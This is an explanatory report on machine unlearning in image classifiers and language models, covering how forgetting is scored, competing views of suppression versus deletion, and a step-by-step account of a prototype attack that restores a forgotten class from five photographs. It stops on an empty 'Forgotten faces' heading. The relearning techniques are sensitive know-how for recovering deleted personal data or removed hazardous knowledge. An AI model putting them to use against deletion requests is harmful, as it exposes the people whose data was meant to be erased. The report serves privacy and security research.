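# Relearning attacks on unlearned neural networks: how forgotten classes and concepts are recovered, and what recovery shows

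## How unlearning works and how forgetting is scored

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned some part of its training data. Much of the interest in it comes from privacy law, particularly the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right to have their personal data erased. A neural network trained on someone's photographs holds traces of them spread through millions of weights, so there is no single record to delete. Researchers have since applied unlearning to mislabelled or poisoned training data, outdated records, harmful biases and, in image generators, whole concepts such as nudity. A relearning attack is any light change to an unlearned model, or any use of its outputs, that brings the forgotten behaviour back. These attacks succeed often enough that people question what the unlearning removed.

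### The parts of a classifier

Most of the basic ideas come from image classifiers, which have two parts. The feature extractor is every layer except the last. It turns an image $x$ into a vector of features, $z = e(x)$. The head is the last layer, and it turns that vector into one raw score per class, called a logit:

$$\text{logits} = Wz + b$$

The matrix $W$ has one row for each class, and $b$ has one bias for each class. The logit of class $c$ is $w_c \cdot z + b_c$, where $w_c$ is that class's row, and it is large when the features $z$ point the same way as $w_c$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the predicted class is the one with the highest logit.

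Unlearning splits the training data into the forget set, which the model should forget, and the retained data, which is everything else. In class unlearning, the forget set contains every example of one class, called the forget class. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) describes the usual goal as a model that behaves as though it had never trained on the forget set and works as well as before on the rest.

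"As though it had never trained" needs something to compare with, and that is the retrained reference: a model trained on the retained data alone. Its starting point varies from paper to paper. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Boundary Unlearning*, trained their network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, from random weights. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, first trained theirs on the hundred classes of the related CIFAR-100 and only then on CIFAR-10. A reference of the second sort already has good general image features, so one should expect it to pick up a missing class faster than a network that started from nothing. (Whether retraining is the right standard at all is in dispute.)

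Exact unlearning trains that reference model and deploys it in place of the old one. This works by construction but takes a lot of compute. In *SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023), retraining a small network on CIFAR-10 without a tenth of its data took about 43 minutes, while the paper's faster method took under three. Retraining a large image generator for every deletion request is impractical, so approximate unlearning starts from the trained weights and adjusts them briefly, aiming for a model that behaves like the reference.

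### How the main methods act

The crudest method, Negative Gradient (NegGrad), reverses ordinary training. Ordinary training lowers the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is, while NegGrad raises it on the forget set. Some versions also train on the retained data at the same time, which greatly affects how much performance the model loses outside the forget set.

Random Label keeps ordinary training but gives each forget example a wrong label picked at random. Chen and colleagues objected that this shifts the boundaries of the other classes at random too. When they looked at a retrained network, it sorted most images of the missing class into particular neighbouring classes. Their Boundary Shrink imitates this. It pushes each forget image a step in the direction that most increases the loss,

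$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L),$$

asks the original model which class the altered image now falls in, and fine-tunes the model to give the unaltered image that label. Their second method, Boundary Expanding, adds an extra "shadow" class to the head, fine-tunes the model to send all forget images there, and then cuts the shadow class off again.

SalUn, the method of Fan and colleagues, updates only the weights that most strongly affect the loss on the forget set. It computes each weight's effect on that loss and freezes the weights that fall below a threshold. The median works well as the threshold, which leaves about half the weights trainable. SalUn then trains these weights on the forget set with random labels, using a second term in the loss to protect the retained data.

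Several methods borrow from distillation, in which one network, the student, learns to copy the output probabilities of another, the teacher. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) introduces SCRUB, in which the teacher is the original model and the student starts as a copy of it. Training pulls the student's outputs toward the teacher's on retained data and pushes them away on forget data. The two aims interfere with each other, so SCRUB alternates between them and finishes with extra passes on the retained data to repair damage. Bad Teacher uses two teachers, a competent one for the retained data and an incompetent, untrained one for the forget data.

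DELETE, from Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupled Distillation to Erase*, needs only the forget set. It takes the original model's probabilities for a forget image, sets the forget class to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. Suppose the original model gives a cat picture 90% cat, 7% dog, 2% fox and 1% lorry. With "cat" as the forget class, the new target is 70% dog, 20% fox and 10% lorry. The reason for this is a small piece of algebra. If $p$ is the target distribution and $q$ the model's output, the distance between them splits into two terms:

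$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \text{KL}(p^{(b)} \,\|\, q^{(b)}) + p_{\setminus u}\,\text{KL}(\hat p \,\|\, \hat q)$$

The first term depends only on how probability is split between the forget class and everything else. The second depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes, and is weighted by $p_{\setminus u}$, the target's total probability for those classes. Zhou and colleagues argue that relabelling methods handle the first term well, but that these methods use a target that puts all the probability on a single wrong class and so discards the natural ranking of the other classes, which DELETE keeps.

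The last family of methods updates only some of the network's layers. *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2022) proposed two simple baselines. EU-k resets the last k layers and trains them on the retained data, with the earlier layers frozen. CF-k fine-tunes the same layers on the retained data without resetting them.

Apart from these two, the goals of all the methods above are defined in terms of the model's outputs. Training also changes the feature extractor somewhat, but the loss does not require the features to stop separating the forget class from the others. EU-k resets some layers completely but leaves all the layers below them unchanged.

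### Scores read from the outputs

The most common score is forget accuracy, the share of forget-class inputs that the model still labels correctly. Some papers instead report the share it labels incorrectly and call this unlearning accuracy, for which higher is better. Retained accuracy is the share of correct labels on everything the model is meant to keep, and most papers report it for both training images and new ones.

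The right forget accuracy depends on what the model should forget and why. When Golatkar and colleagues removed only a hundred images of one CIFAR-10 class, the reference model, retrained without them, got 19.3% of them wrong because it had learned the class from the other images. A model that got all hundred wrong would have forgotten too much. Kurmanji and colleagues add that someone removing a harmful bias wants the highest possible error on the forget set, while someone protecting privacy wants an error only as high as the reference's, because unusually poor performance on an example can reveal that it was deleted. When a whole class is removed, the reference has no examples of it to learn from, so its forget accuracy, and therefore the target, is 0%.

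Membership inference, the standard privacy score, measures how well an attacker can tell whether a given example was in the training set. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2020) used a simple version in *Forgetting Outside the Box*. Models tend to be more confident on images they trained on, so the researchers trained a small classifier to distinguish retained training images from test images by the entropy of the model's output probabilities (a measure of how spread out they are). They then ran the classifier on the forget set. If unlearning worked well, the classifier should label forget images as training data about as often as it does for the retrained reference. A higher rate means traces remain, and a much lower one means the images now stand out in a different way. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny showed that the choice of attack also matters, since an attack that uses the probabilities of the classes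 most similar to the forgotten one can detect unlearned models that had passed earlier tests.

None of these scores measures the network's internals, and the first two are easy to satisfy. Subtracting a huge number from $b_f$, the bias of the forget class in a trained classifier, prevents that class from ever having the highest logit, so forget accuracy is 0%. Retained images that the model classified correctly before are still classified correctly, because their highest logits have not changed. The feature extractor and $W$ are also unchanged, and adding the number back restores the class completely.

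Golatkar and colleagues tested something nearly this crude, a baseline called Hiding, which removes the forget class's row from the head. These are their error rates for forgetting a whole CIFAR-10 class:

| Model | Error on forget class | Error on retained training data | Error on test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% | 14.4% |
| Retrained reference | 100% | 0% | 21.1% |
| Hiding | 100% | 0% | 21.0% |
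| Negative Gradient | 100% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Random Labels | 88.1% | 0% | 20.7% |

By these numbers, Hiding almost perfectly matches retraining. In their example of handwritten digits, a system that drops "9" from its list of possible answers will label every 9 as something else, but may still retain everything it learned about 9s.

Goel and colleagues found the same weakness in a 110-layer network, where retraining only the last layer was enough to reach the reference's scores on class removal. So they designed a harder test, in which they swapped the labels of some images between two similar classes, such as cats and dogs, trained a network on the result, and then used each method to unlearn the mislabelled images. Retraining only the last layer left much of the confusion between the two classes in place, and the confusion shrank as they retrained more layers. More recently, Ha, Park and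 Yoon (2026), in *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, plotted the features of several unlearned CIFAR-10 models and found that the forget class still formed a cluster, though the models no longer predicted it.

### Relearning speed as a test

When a model's outputs don't show whether it has forgotten a class, one can teach it the class again and measure how long that takes. Golatkar and colleagues introduced this test in their 2019 paper and called it relearn time. They fine-tuned each unlearned model on data that included the forget set and recorded the first epoch (one full pass through the data) at which its loss on the forget set fell below a fixed threshold. Models unlearned with Negative Gradient or Random Labels, which both look good in the table, relearned the class very quickly. Models unlearned with the paper's own methods, which add noise to the weights that matter most for the forget set,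 took longer and came closer to the reference, but they had 2 to 3% error on retained data that the original model had classified perfectly. The 2020 paper set the threshold at the original model's loss and described relearn time as a proxy for the information left in the weights.

A proxy is about right. The raw number means little alone, because even the reference learns the class eventually. The Anamnesis Index corrects for that by dividing one relearn time by another. As the survey *Machine Unlearning for Traditional Models and Large Language Models* (2024) defines it,

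$$\text{AIN} = \frac{t_{\text{unlearned}}}{t_{\text{scratch}}}$$

where each $t$ is the time a model needs to come within a chosen margin, α%, of the original model's accuracy on the forget set. The upper one belongs to the unlearned model and the lower one to a model trained from scratch. If the unlearned model needs 3 epochs and the other needs 30, the index is 0.1. Another survey, *Machine Unlearning* (2024), reads values near 1 as effective unlearning and values far below 1 as a sign that information remains.

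Goel and colleagues argued that relearn times may not be comparable, because somebody has to choose the threshold and unlearning methods differ in learning rate, in how fast the loss falls afterwards and in how low it can go. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) argues that a time in seconds shows little about how relearning proceeds, and proposes a measure based on how training converges.

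Relearning speed can reveal differences between models whose outputs are almost identical. *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, an online essay, gives a clear example. The researchers trained two student networks to copy an "oracle" that had never acquired an unwanted capability. One student started as a model that had the capability, and the other started from random weights. Both ended up with outputs almost identical to the oracle's. When the researchers fine-tuned all three on the forget data, the first student recovered the capability rapidly, while the second learned it about as slowly as the oracle did.

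### What an attacker may hold

Relearn time is measured with plenty of data, including the entire forget set. Real attackers may have much less, and the attacks they can use depend on the data they have.

The weakest attacker has black-box access and sees only outputs, for instance through a web service that accepts images and returns probabilities. An attacker with white-box access has the weights, and can read or edit the head, record the features or fine-tune the network. Because the outputs come from the weights, queries can never reveal more about the forget set than the weights contain, and Golatkar and colleagues calculated that a limited number of queries should reveal far less. A network that only hides an output can therefore seem, from outside, to have forgotten. In their 2020 paper, they do not count this as forgetting, because the information stays in the model.

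Besides the weights, an attacker may have data. Ha and colleagues assume a handful of images of the forgotten class, which for a face-recognition system anyone could collect from social media. They add that the attacker may well be the company running the service, which already has the weights and has certified that the person's data is gone. Other attacks use retained data or a substitute for it. Some need the original checkpoint from before unlearning, to compare it with the unlearned model. The attack in *Source-Free Class Relearning* (Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, 2026) needs only the unlearned model and the identity of the missing class, which is less than any other white-box attack covered here.

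More data makes an attack stronger but its success harder to interpret. Dehghani and colleagues note that labelled examples can teach a network a class it had truly lost, so recovery alone is weak evidence that the network retained the class. They correct for this by running the same attack on the retrained reference and subtracting the reference's recovery from the unlearned model's. If the attack raises forget accuracy from zero to 80% in the unlearned model and from zero to 70% in the reference, the excess recovery is 10 points. Only this excess counts as evidence that the unlearned model kept something the reference never had.

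## Views of what a successful recovery shows

Not everyone would subtract the recovery measured in the retrained reference model. Many researchers take any easy recovery as proof that the unlearned model had only hidden the class. Others want the class removed from the features even where a retrained model's features would still contain it. There is also a case for ignoring the features when users see only outputs. People who hold these views often agree on the measurements but disagree about the purpose of unlearning.

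### Suppression

When a relearning attack brings a class back with only a light change, the usual interpretation is that the class was in the network all along. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) distinguish deletion, which removes the representations specific to a class from every layer, from suppression, which leaves them in the intermediate layers and masks them at the output. If changing a model's internal activations restores the right predictions, they conclude that the model had only suppressed the class.

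Learning a subject from scratch takes a lot of text, so if a few paragraphs bring it back, most of it must still have been in the model, unless the paragraphs contained the answers. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, designed their attack on language models to rule this out. They fine-tune on text that is related to the forgotten material but does not answer the test questions, and call this "relearning" to distinguish it from "learning". (An earlier experiment had used the first three Harry Potter novels, which directly answer some of its test questions.) In one case, a model had unlearned facts about an invented author. After fine-tuning on questions about one of the author's books, it could name another, *Le Petit Sultan*, whose title did not appear in the fine-tuning text. Because the author doesn't exist, the model almost certainly learned the title from the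 data it should have forgotten. Hu and colleagues attribute the recovery to the two titles occurring together in the original training data, so that strengthening one also brings back the other.

In *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026), Gao, Unal and colleagues found that standard unlearning methods for image classifiers appear to succeed mostly because of a mismatch between the head and the features, much like the Hiding baseline. Late in training, the features of each class cluster tightly around their average, and the class's row in the head points in the same direction as that average, a pattern called neural collapse. After unlearning, the rows for retained classes still lined up with their class averages, but the forget class's row did not. Gao and colleagues call this kind of forgetting "shallow" and use "deep" only for forgetting that reaches the features. Zhou and colleagues also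 want forgetting to reach the features, and tested DELETE with the head frozen so that any forgetting had to happen in the feature extractor.

A model that can't relearn hasn't necessarily forgotten well, since it may simply be broken. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, therefore take two measurements. Write $E(\theta, T)$ for a model's performance on a task $T$, with $\theta_0$ the original model, $\theta_u$ the unlearned one and $\theta_r$ the same model after relearning:

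$$\Delta_u(T_{\text{retain}}) = E(\theta_0, T_{\text{retain}}) - E(\theta_u, T_{\text{retain}})$$

$$\Delta_r(T_{\text{forget}}) = E(\theta_0, T_{\text{forget}}) - E(\theta_r, T_{\text{forget}})$$

Xu and colleagues count unlearning as genuine only if it doesn't damage retained tasks and relearning can't undo it using no more data than the forget set contained. A large $\Delta_u$ on retained tasks indicates damage, and a $\Delta_r$ near zero on the forget task means that relearning undid the forgetting. After a single deletion request, relearning often brought their language models almost back to their original state. Some models failed at everything after unlearning but recovered after brief fine-tuning, so such a failure doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.

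### The retraining standard

Another possible explanation for easy recovery is that any good network would learn the class that fast. A network that can tell dogs, horses and deer apart already has much of what it needs to recognize cats. On this view, unlearning only has to produce the model that would have existed without the data. Someone who asks a company to delete their photographs is asking to be treated as if the company had never had them. A model trained without the photographs meets that request, because it learned everything it can do from other people's data.

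Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, turn this into a test. Take an unlearned model $U$ and a reference $R$ that they retrained from random weights without the forget set. Fine-tune both in the same way, on the retained data plus a small set $S$ of forget examples, and measure accuracy $A$ on the forget examples outside $S$. The unlearned model passes if

$$A(U, S) \le A(R, S).$$

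So the unlearned model may recover as much as the reference does, but no more. The set $S$ can even be empty, which means fine-tuning on retained data alone. This raised the accuracy of several unlearned models from about 50% to nearly 100% on a forget set of unusual images, while the reference stayed at 50%. The extra accuracy very likely came from the original training.

Dehghani and colleagues apply the same logic to whole classes, with a separate reference for each class because some classes are easier to relearn than others. These references matter because their attack raised forget accuracy to between 12% and 54%, depending on the class, even in CIFAR-10 networks that had never trained on the class. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) applies the idea to language models, taking as its ideal a retrained model that does not recover the forgotten text after fine-tuning on harmless data.

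This standard needs a reference, though, and sometimes nobody can define one. Siddiqui and colleagues chose small image classifiers and individual training examples for this reason. If the aim is to remove knowledge of bioweapons from a language model, nobody can draw an exact line between dangerous and ordinary biology or find every document that taught the dangerous part. Scores also shift with the wording of the questions. A language model can also infer things it never read, so some of what an attacker extracts isn't a failure of unlearning. Retraining also takes a lot of computation, and Jang and colleagues designed a test that doesn't require it.

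### Knowledge deletion

Suppose a company's network turns faces into feature vectors, which its customers use to build their own recognizers. One person asks the company to delete their photographs, and it retrains the network without them. A customer who has some pictures of the person can still run them through the new network, train a small classifier on the features and recognize the person.

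This is the example that Cai, Kim and Joo (2026), in *Forgotten but Recognizable*, use to argue that retraining is too weak a standard. Good features separate even classes that the network never saw, and the more accurate the network, the better they do so. Removing the data therefore doesn't remove the class from the features. Knowledge deletion, as they define it, sets a direct limit on what a recipient can do:

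- The forget classes are *unrecognizable* if no probe of a given kind, trained on the released features with the correct labels, gets more than a small share $\gamma$ of new forget-class inputs right.
- They are *undetectable* if no detector of a given kind can tell forget-class features from the rest much better than chance.

Knowledge deletion requires only that a linear probe be unable to recognize the classes. Undetectability is stricter, because features can be scrambled beyond recognition and still look unusual. In the face service, a customer might not be able to identify someone but could still notice that the person had asked for deletion.

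Cai and colleagues also have a method that meets their standard in most of their tests. It replaces each forget-class feature with one that resembles a feature from a remaining class, so new classifiers rarely recognize the forgotten classes. But the method leaves the network unchanged. The company keeps the weights private and edits the features before releasing them, which is suppression by Jang and colleagues' definition. Anyone who obtained the weights could recover the original features.

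*Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026) takes a middle position. It measures how much a probe can recover from the features, but counts only the amount beyond what a probe can recover from a retrained model. The face company's retrained network therefore gets a perfect score, though it fails the standard of Cai and colleagues.

### Forgetting at the output

Researchers rarely defend the view that forgetting at the output is enough. The argument for it is that if users have only black-box access, what the inner layers encode does not affect them, and none of them can carry out a white-box relearning attack.

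Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, come closest to this position without adopting it. Writing about generative models, these computer scientists and legal scholars separate two goals that people often confuse: removing the effect of training data from a model, and suppressing content in its outputs. They write that suppression seems to be what people really care about in many cases, and that a reasonable effort at it may be enough in some legal settings. They cite a 2019 right-to-be-forgotten ruling in which the EU's highest court required Google to hide certain results from people searching in EU countries, but did not necessarily require it to delete the underlying information.

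A better argument is that removing training data doesn't guarantee that a model won't output similar content. The image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on images with Creative Commons licences, but it can still draw a recognizable Mickey Mouse because those images include photographs people took at Disney World. Someone who wants to keep Mickey Mouse out of the outputs gains little from retraining and needs a filter. The filter has to recognize Mickey Mouse, so the system as a whole still contains information about him.

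Bogen and colleagues also state clearly that suppression can't replace removal where a law requires removal. The assumption that users can reach only a model's outputs holds in fewer cases than one might think. Some companies publish their models' weights, and the released models come without the company's filters. Hu and colleagues note that an attacker may not need the weights, because some companies let customers fine-tune hosted models. The company itself always has full access to its model.

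European regulators have taken a position that partly conflicts with the output view. In its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data-protection authorities, sets out when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. The EDPB accepts that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to reveal them. Clean outputs are therefore not enough to make a model anonymous, because the chance of extracting personal data directly from the model must be insignificant, as must the chance of obtaining them through queries. But the test covers only means that someone is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and other information needed. The EDPB adds that regulators may reach different conclusions about a public model and one that only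 employees can use, which partly supports the argument about access.

### Which aim needs which standard

Much of the disagreement comes from people having different aims. Privacy alone covers at least two. A person may object that a company used their data without consent, and retraining without the data answers that objection. Bogen and colleagues suggest that in such a case it may not matter if the model can still infer things about the person from data that other people agreed to share. But if the person objects to being recognized or profiled, retraining can fail completely. In another of their examples, a company retrains a model without one person's records, but when a user types in that person's address and a few other details, the model infers the person's health from the records of similar people. Only a limit on the features or the outputs would help.

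When the goal is to remove a dangerous capability, recovery should be judged by how much time, money and expertise an attacker needs, compared with what they could manage without the model. Excess recovery doesn't measure this. If an unlearned model and a retrained one both regain bioweapons knowledge after an afternoon of fine-tuning, the excess is zero but both are equally dangerous. It is still useful to know whether the knowledge was hidden or deleted, since hidden knowledge is probably easier to recover. Retraining may not remove the capability either. As Bogen and colleagues point out, someone can derive the formulas of toxic molecules from high-school chemistry, which few people would want to delete.

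Compliance depends on the law in question. An order to remove particular records from the training data requires retraining or a method with provably similar results, while an order like the one in the Google case requires suppression. Copyright infringement depends largely on whether an output is too similar to a protected work, which neither forget accuracy nor a probe measures. Bogen and colleagues expect that judges and regulators may accept best efforts and ask whether a developer took reasonable steps.

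### Where the views part

A recovery shows that information was suppressed rather than erased only if the attack didn't supply that information itself. Dehghani and colleagues raise this concern about labelled examples. The attack of Jang and colleagues, which copies feature values from the original model into the unlearned one, also seems to bring the class in from outside. The recoveries by Hu and colleagues, who used filtered text, and by Siddiqui and colleagues, who used only retained data, are much harder to dismiss for this reason. The concern hardly matters for Cai and colleagues, because the threat they consider is a customer who brings labelled photographs.

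People also disagree about whether a model that never saw the class recovers it just as well, and about what that would mean. Jang and colleagues restored a forgotten class almost completely in a retrained model and concluded that retraining had failed to delete it. A defender of the retraining standard would say that if an unlearned model recovers the class equally well, this doesn't show that unlearning failed. It's also doubtful that this retrained model had never seen the forgotten class, which was birds, because it started from a checkpoint pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a large collection of labelled photographs that includes many birds.

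Retention can be checked without a reference by fine-tuning on some of the forgotten items and testing whether the others return. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), fine-tuning on a tenth of the forget set raised a language model's accuracy on the rest from zero to over 60% in the worst case. When the items are separate facts, such recovery is strong evidence that the model retained them, since learning one person's birthplace doesn't teach it another's. The evidence is much weaker for image classes, because a network that has just learned cats from five photographs will recognize other cats whether or not it remembered them. Siddiqui and colleagues partly avoid this problem by using unusual images, which a network can't easily classify correctly from learning the rest of the class.

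It is also unclear whether any method can meet the stricter standards. Retraining does meet the retraining standard, by definition, which gives methods that need less compute a target. Xu and colleagues found lasting forgetting without wider damage extremely hard to produce, though they reported one case that seemed to achieve it. Jang and colleagues could not restore anything after EU-K, although information about the class may remain in the layers that EU-K doesn't reset. A failed attack does not rule out that a better one would succeed. Cai and colleagues deal with this by specifying the kind of probe in their definition, which makes the standard possible to meet but leaves open what a different kind of probe would find.

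## Recovering a class from a few images: the prototype attack

Ha and colleagues' Prototypical Relearning Attack can often restore a forgotten class without any training, using only the unlearned model's weights and five labelled photographs of the class. The attacker keeps the feature extractor unchanged and replaces one row of the head with numbers calculated from the photographs. On some unlearned models, this raises accuracy on the forgotten class from 0% to almost 100%. But the attack also works, usually less well, on networks that never trained on the class, which makes its success hard to interpret.

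### How the attack works

Images of the forget class often still form a cluster in feature space after unlearning, and the attack relies on this. An attacker can estimate the cluster's location by averaging the features of a few of these images. The average is also a sensible guess at the missing row of the head, because neural collapse aligns each class's row with the average of its features.

The attacker first runs $k$ images of the forgotten class $c$ through the feature extractor $e$ and averages the results. This average is the class's prototype:

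$$p_c = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e(x_i)$$

When $k = 1$, the prototype is the feature vector of a single image, and Ha and colleagues report that this can be enough to recover the class.

Next, the attacker turns the prototype into a row of the head. The idea comes from prototypical networks, a 2017 method for learning new classes from a few examples, which gives each image the label of the nearest prototype. "Nearest" can mean the smallest squared distance. For an image with features $z$, that distance is

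$$\|z - p_c\|^2 = \|z\|^2 - 2\,p_c \cdot z + \|p_c\|^2.$$

The term $\|z\|^2$ is the same for every class, so the nearest prototype is the one with the largest value of $2\,p_c \cdot z - \|p_c\|^2$. This has the form of a logit, with $2p_c$ as the row and $-\|p_c\|^2$ as the bias. "Nearest" can also mean the highest cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(z, p_c) = \frac{p_c \cdot z}{\|z\|\,\|p_c\|}$$

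Here too $\|z\|$ is the same for every class, so the row is $p_c / \|p_c\|$, the prototype scaled to length 1, and the bias is zero. Ha and colleagues used this version in their main experiments.

Finally, the attacker mixes the new row $\hat w_c$ with the row $w_c^{(u)}$ that unlearning left behind:

$$w_c^\star = \alpha\,\hat w_c + (1-\alpha)\,w_c^{(u)}$$

The attack updates the bias in the same way. At $\alpha = 0$ nothing changes, and at $\alpha = 1$ the new row replaces the old one entirely. A higher $\alpha$ recovers more of the forgotten class but also causes the model to assign more images from other classes to it. Ha and colleagues therefore let accuracy on the retained data fall by at most one percentage point, assuming that the model's owner wouldn't notice so small a change.

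The algebra assumes that every class has a prototype row, but the attack replaces only the forgotten class's row. The new row has length 1, while the trained rows may be much longer and have their own biases. If they are longer, the new row can score lower than a trained row even on images whose features point in exactly its direction. Low recovery may therefore result from this mismatch in scale and be weak evidence about the features.

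### A worked example

Suppose a network has two features and three classes, and all the biases are zero. The rows for the retained classes are A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1). Unlearning has pushed the row for the forgotten class to C = (−1, −1), so C gets a negative score on any image with positive features. The attacker averages the features of five images of class C and gets (0.7, 0.7), which becomes (0.707, 0.707) when scaled to length 1.

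The table gives the scores for one C-image and two A-images at several values of $\alpha$.

| Image and features | α | A | B | C | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-image (0.8, 0.6) | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | −1.40 | A |
| C-image (0.8, 0.6) | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.21 | A |
| C-image (0.8, 0.6) | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.87 | C |
| C-image (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.99 | C |
| A-image (1, 0.1) | 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.78 | A |
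| A-image (1, 0.5) | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.93 | A |
| A-image (1, 0.5) | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.06 | C |

At $\alpha = 0.5$ the old row still keeps the score for C below zero, so the attack fails even though the features haven't changed. At $\alpha = 1$ the attack recovers the C-image's label and the first A-image keeps its label, but the second A-image, which lies nearer to the C cluster, switches to C. At $\alpha = 0.95$ all three labels are correct. If the row for A were (2, 0), the C-image would score 1.60 for A, and no $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 would recover its label.

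### Why fine-tuning on the same images failed

Ha and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the unlearned model on a few forgotten images. Such attacks work on language models but mostly failed on image classifiers. The one partial success, on a model unlearned with Boundary Shrink, badly damaged the model's general accuracy. Ha and colleagues say that fine-tuning attacks fail to exploit the cluster.

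The formula for a training step suggests why. With the standard loss for classifiers, one step on the forgotten images changes the row for class $c$ by

$$\Delta w_c = \eta \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \bigl(1 - q_c(x_i)\bigr)\, e(x_i),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $q_c(x_i)$ is the probability that the model gives class $c$ for image $x_i$. (Dehghani and colleagues use the same formula to analyse an attack of their own.) Just after unlearning, $q_c$ is close to zero, so the change is roughly $\eta\, p_c$. Fine-tuning therefore does move the row toward the prototype, but by a tiny amount each time. In the example above, a step with a learning rate of 0.01 moves C from (−1, −1) to about (−0.993, −0.993), and the C-image would need well over a hundred such steps to get its label back. Ha and colleagues fine-tuned for one epoch, which on five images is five steps at most. The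 prototype attack skips the steps and writes in the end point.

With larger or more steps, the model can also start labelling nearly everything as the forgotten class. Fine-tuning usually changes the feature extractor and the other rows too, and this labelling lowers the loss because the five pictures include no examples of the classes that the model should keep. This probably happened to the Boundary Shrink model.

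The experiment shows that very short fine-tuning on a few images fails. Longer fine-tuning with some retained images mixed in might still work, and the relearn-time tests by Golatkar and colleagues, which used the whole forget set, did recover classes quickly.

### Results with five images

The main experiments used ResNet-18, a small, common image network. Ha and colleagues unlearned one randomly chosen class of CIFAR-10, and ten classes of CIFAR-100 at once. They attacked each model with five images per class, measured accuracy on the forget class's training images, and averaged three runs.

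Three of the methods they tested have not yet been described in this report. Fisher is one of Golatkar and colleagues' noise-adding methods. Learn to Unlearn trains the model to misclassify the forget images and uses altered copies of them to protect other knowledge. UNSC changes the weights only in directions that barely affect the retained classes.

In the table, "recovered" is forget accuracy after the attack, and "excess" is that accuracy minus the retrained reference's. Retained accuracy was measured before the attack.

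| Model | CIFAR-10 recovered | CIFAR-10 excess | CIFAR-100 retained accuracy | CIFAR-100 recovered | CIFAR-100 excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 58.70% | – | 99.99% | 44.58% | – |
| Boundary Expand | 99.98% | +41 | 99.98% | 100.00% | +55 |
| SalUn | 95.34% | +37 | 22.89% | 11.70% | −33 |
| DELETE | 83.84% | +25 | 98.77% | 31.72% | −13 |
| Boundary Shrink | 72.96% | +14 | 12.86% | 8.84% | −36 |
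| UNSC | 71.10% | +12 | 99.79% | 73.62% | +29 |
| Random Label | 64.08% | +5 | 23.58% | 30.18% | −14 |
| Fisher | 23.92% | −35 | 99.93% | 96.74% | +52 |
| Learn to Unlearn | 22.34% | −36 | 93.09% | 11.80% | −33 |
| Negative Gradient | 2.54% | −56 | 16.37% | 10.98% | −34 |

Boundary Expand is the clearest case of suppression. Its temporary shadow class requires little change to the feature extractor. The attack restored the forgotten class almost perfectly on both datasets, and the model still performed well on the other classes.

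On CIFAR-100, SalUn's accuracy on the retained training images dropped to 23%, and Random Label, Negative Gradient and Boundary Shrink collapsed in the same way. An attacker can't find a cluster of forgotten images in a network that can no longer tell most of its other classes apart. The negative excess of these four models is therefore no evidence of careful deletion, even though it makes SalUn seem far more resistant on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. All three methods with a positive excess on CIFAR-100 had kept more than 99% of their retained accuracy.

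The results for DELETE are harder to interpret. The attack recovers 25 points more from DELETE than from the reference on CIFAR-10, but 13 points less on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, DELETE had lost only about one point of retained accuracy before the attack, and it lost almost five more during it, falling from 98.77% to 93.89%. That loss exceeds the one-point limit Ha and colleagues had set, so even an attack stronger than the rules allowed recovered less of the class from DELETE than from the reference.

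The size of the excess also depends on $\alpha$. Ha and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 attack at fixed values and found the following forget accuracies:

| α | Retrained reference | DELETE | SalUn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.70% | 90.92% | 97.42% |
| 0.8 | 27.40% | 70.76% | 94.70% |
| 0.6 | 2.24% | 29.28% | 76.18% |
| 0.4 | 0.00% | 3.66% | 36.08% |

DELETE exceeds the reference by 32 points at $\alpha = 1$, 43 at 0.8 and 27 at 0.6. The 25-point gap in the main results probably comes from using different values of $\alpha$ for the two models, since the reference's 58.70% matches its result at $\alpha = 1$, while DELETE's 83.84% falls between its results at 1 and 0.8. The reference lost only 0.14 points of retained accuracy at $\alpha = 1$, so the one-point limit left room for a stronger attack, but $\alpha$ can't go above 1.

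The reference's recovery falls fastest of the three as $\alpha$ drops, possibly because of its head. A network that trains on nine classes with ten outputs learns to give the unused output a low score on every image, so its row for the missing class probably ends up pointing away from all the features. When $\alpha$ is below 1, the attack keeps part of that row, so recovery depends on how strongly the head suppresses the class as well as how well the features separate it. Setting $\alpha = 1$ is better for judging the features alone.

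Ha and colleagues don't treat the retrained model as the standard to match. They want unlearning to stop anyone from recognizing or quickly recovering the class, and on that view 58.70% is a failure of retraining too. (Their proposed defence, Spotter, scatters the forget class's features so that an average of a few is of little use.)

### Forgotten faces

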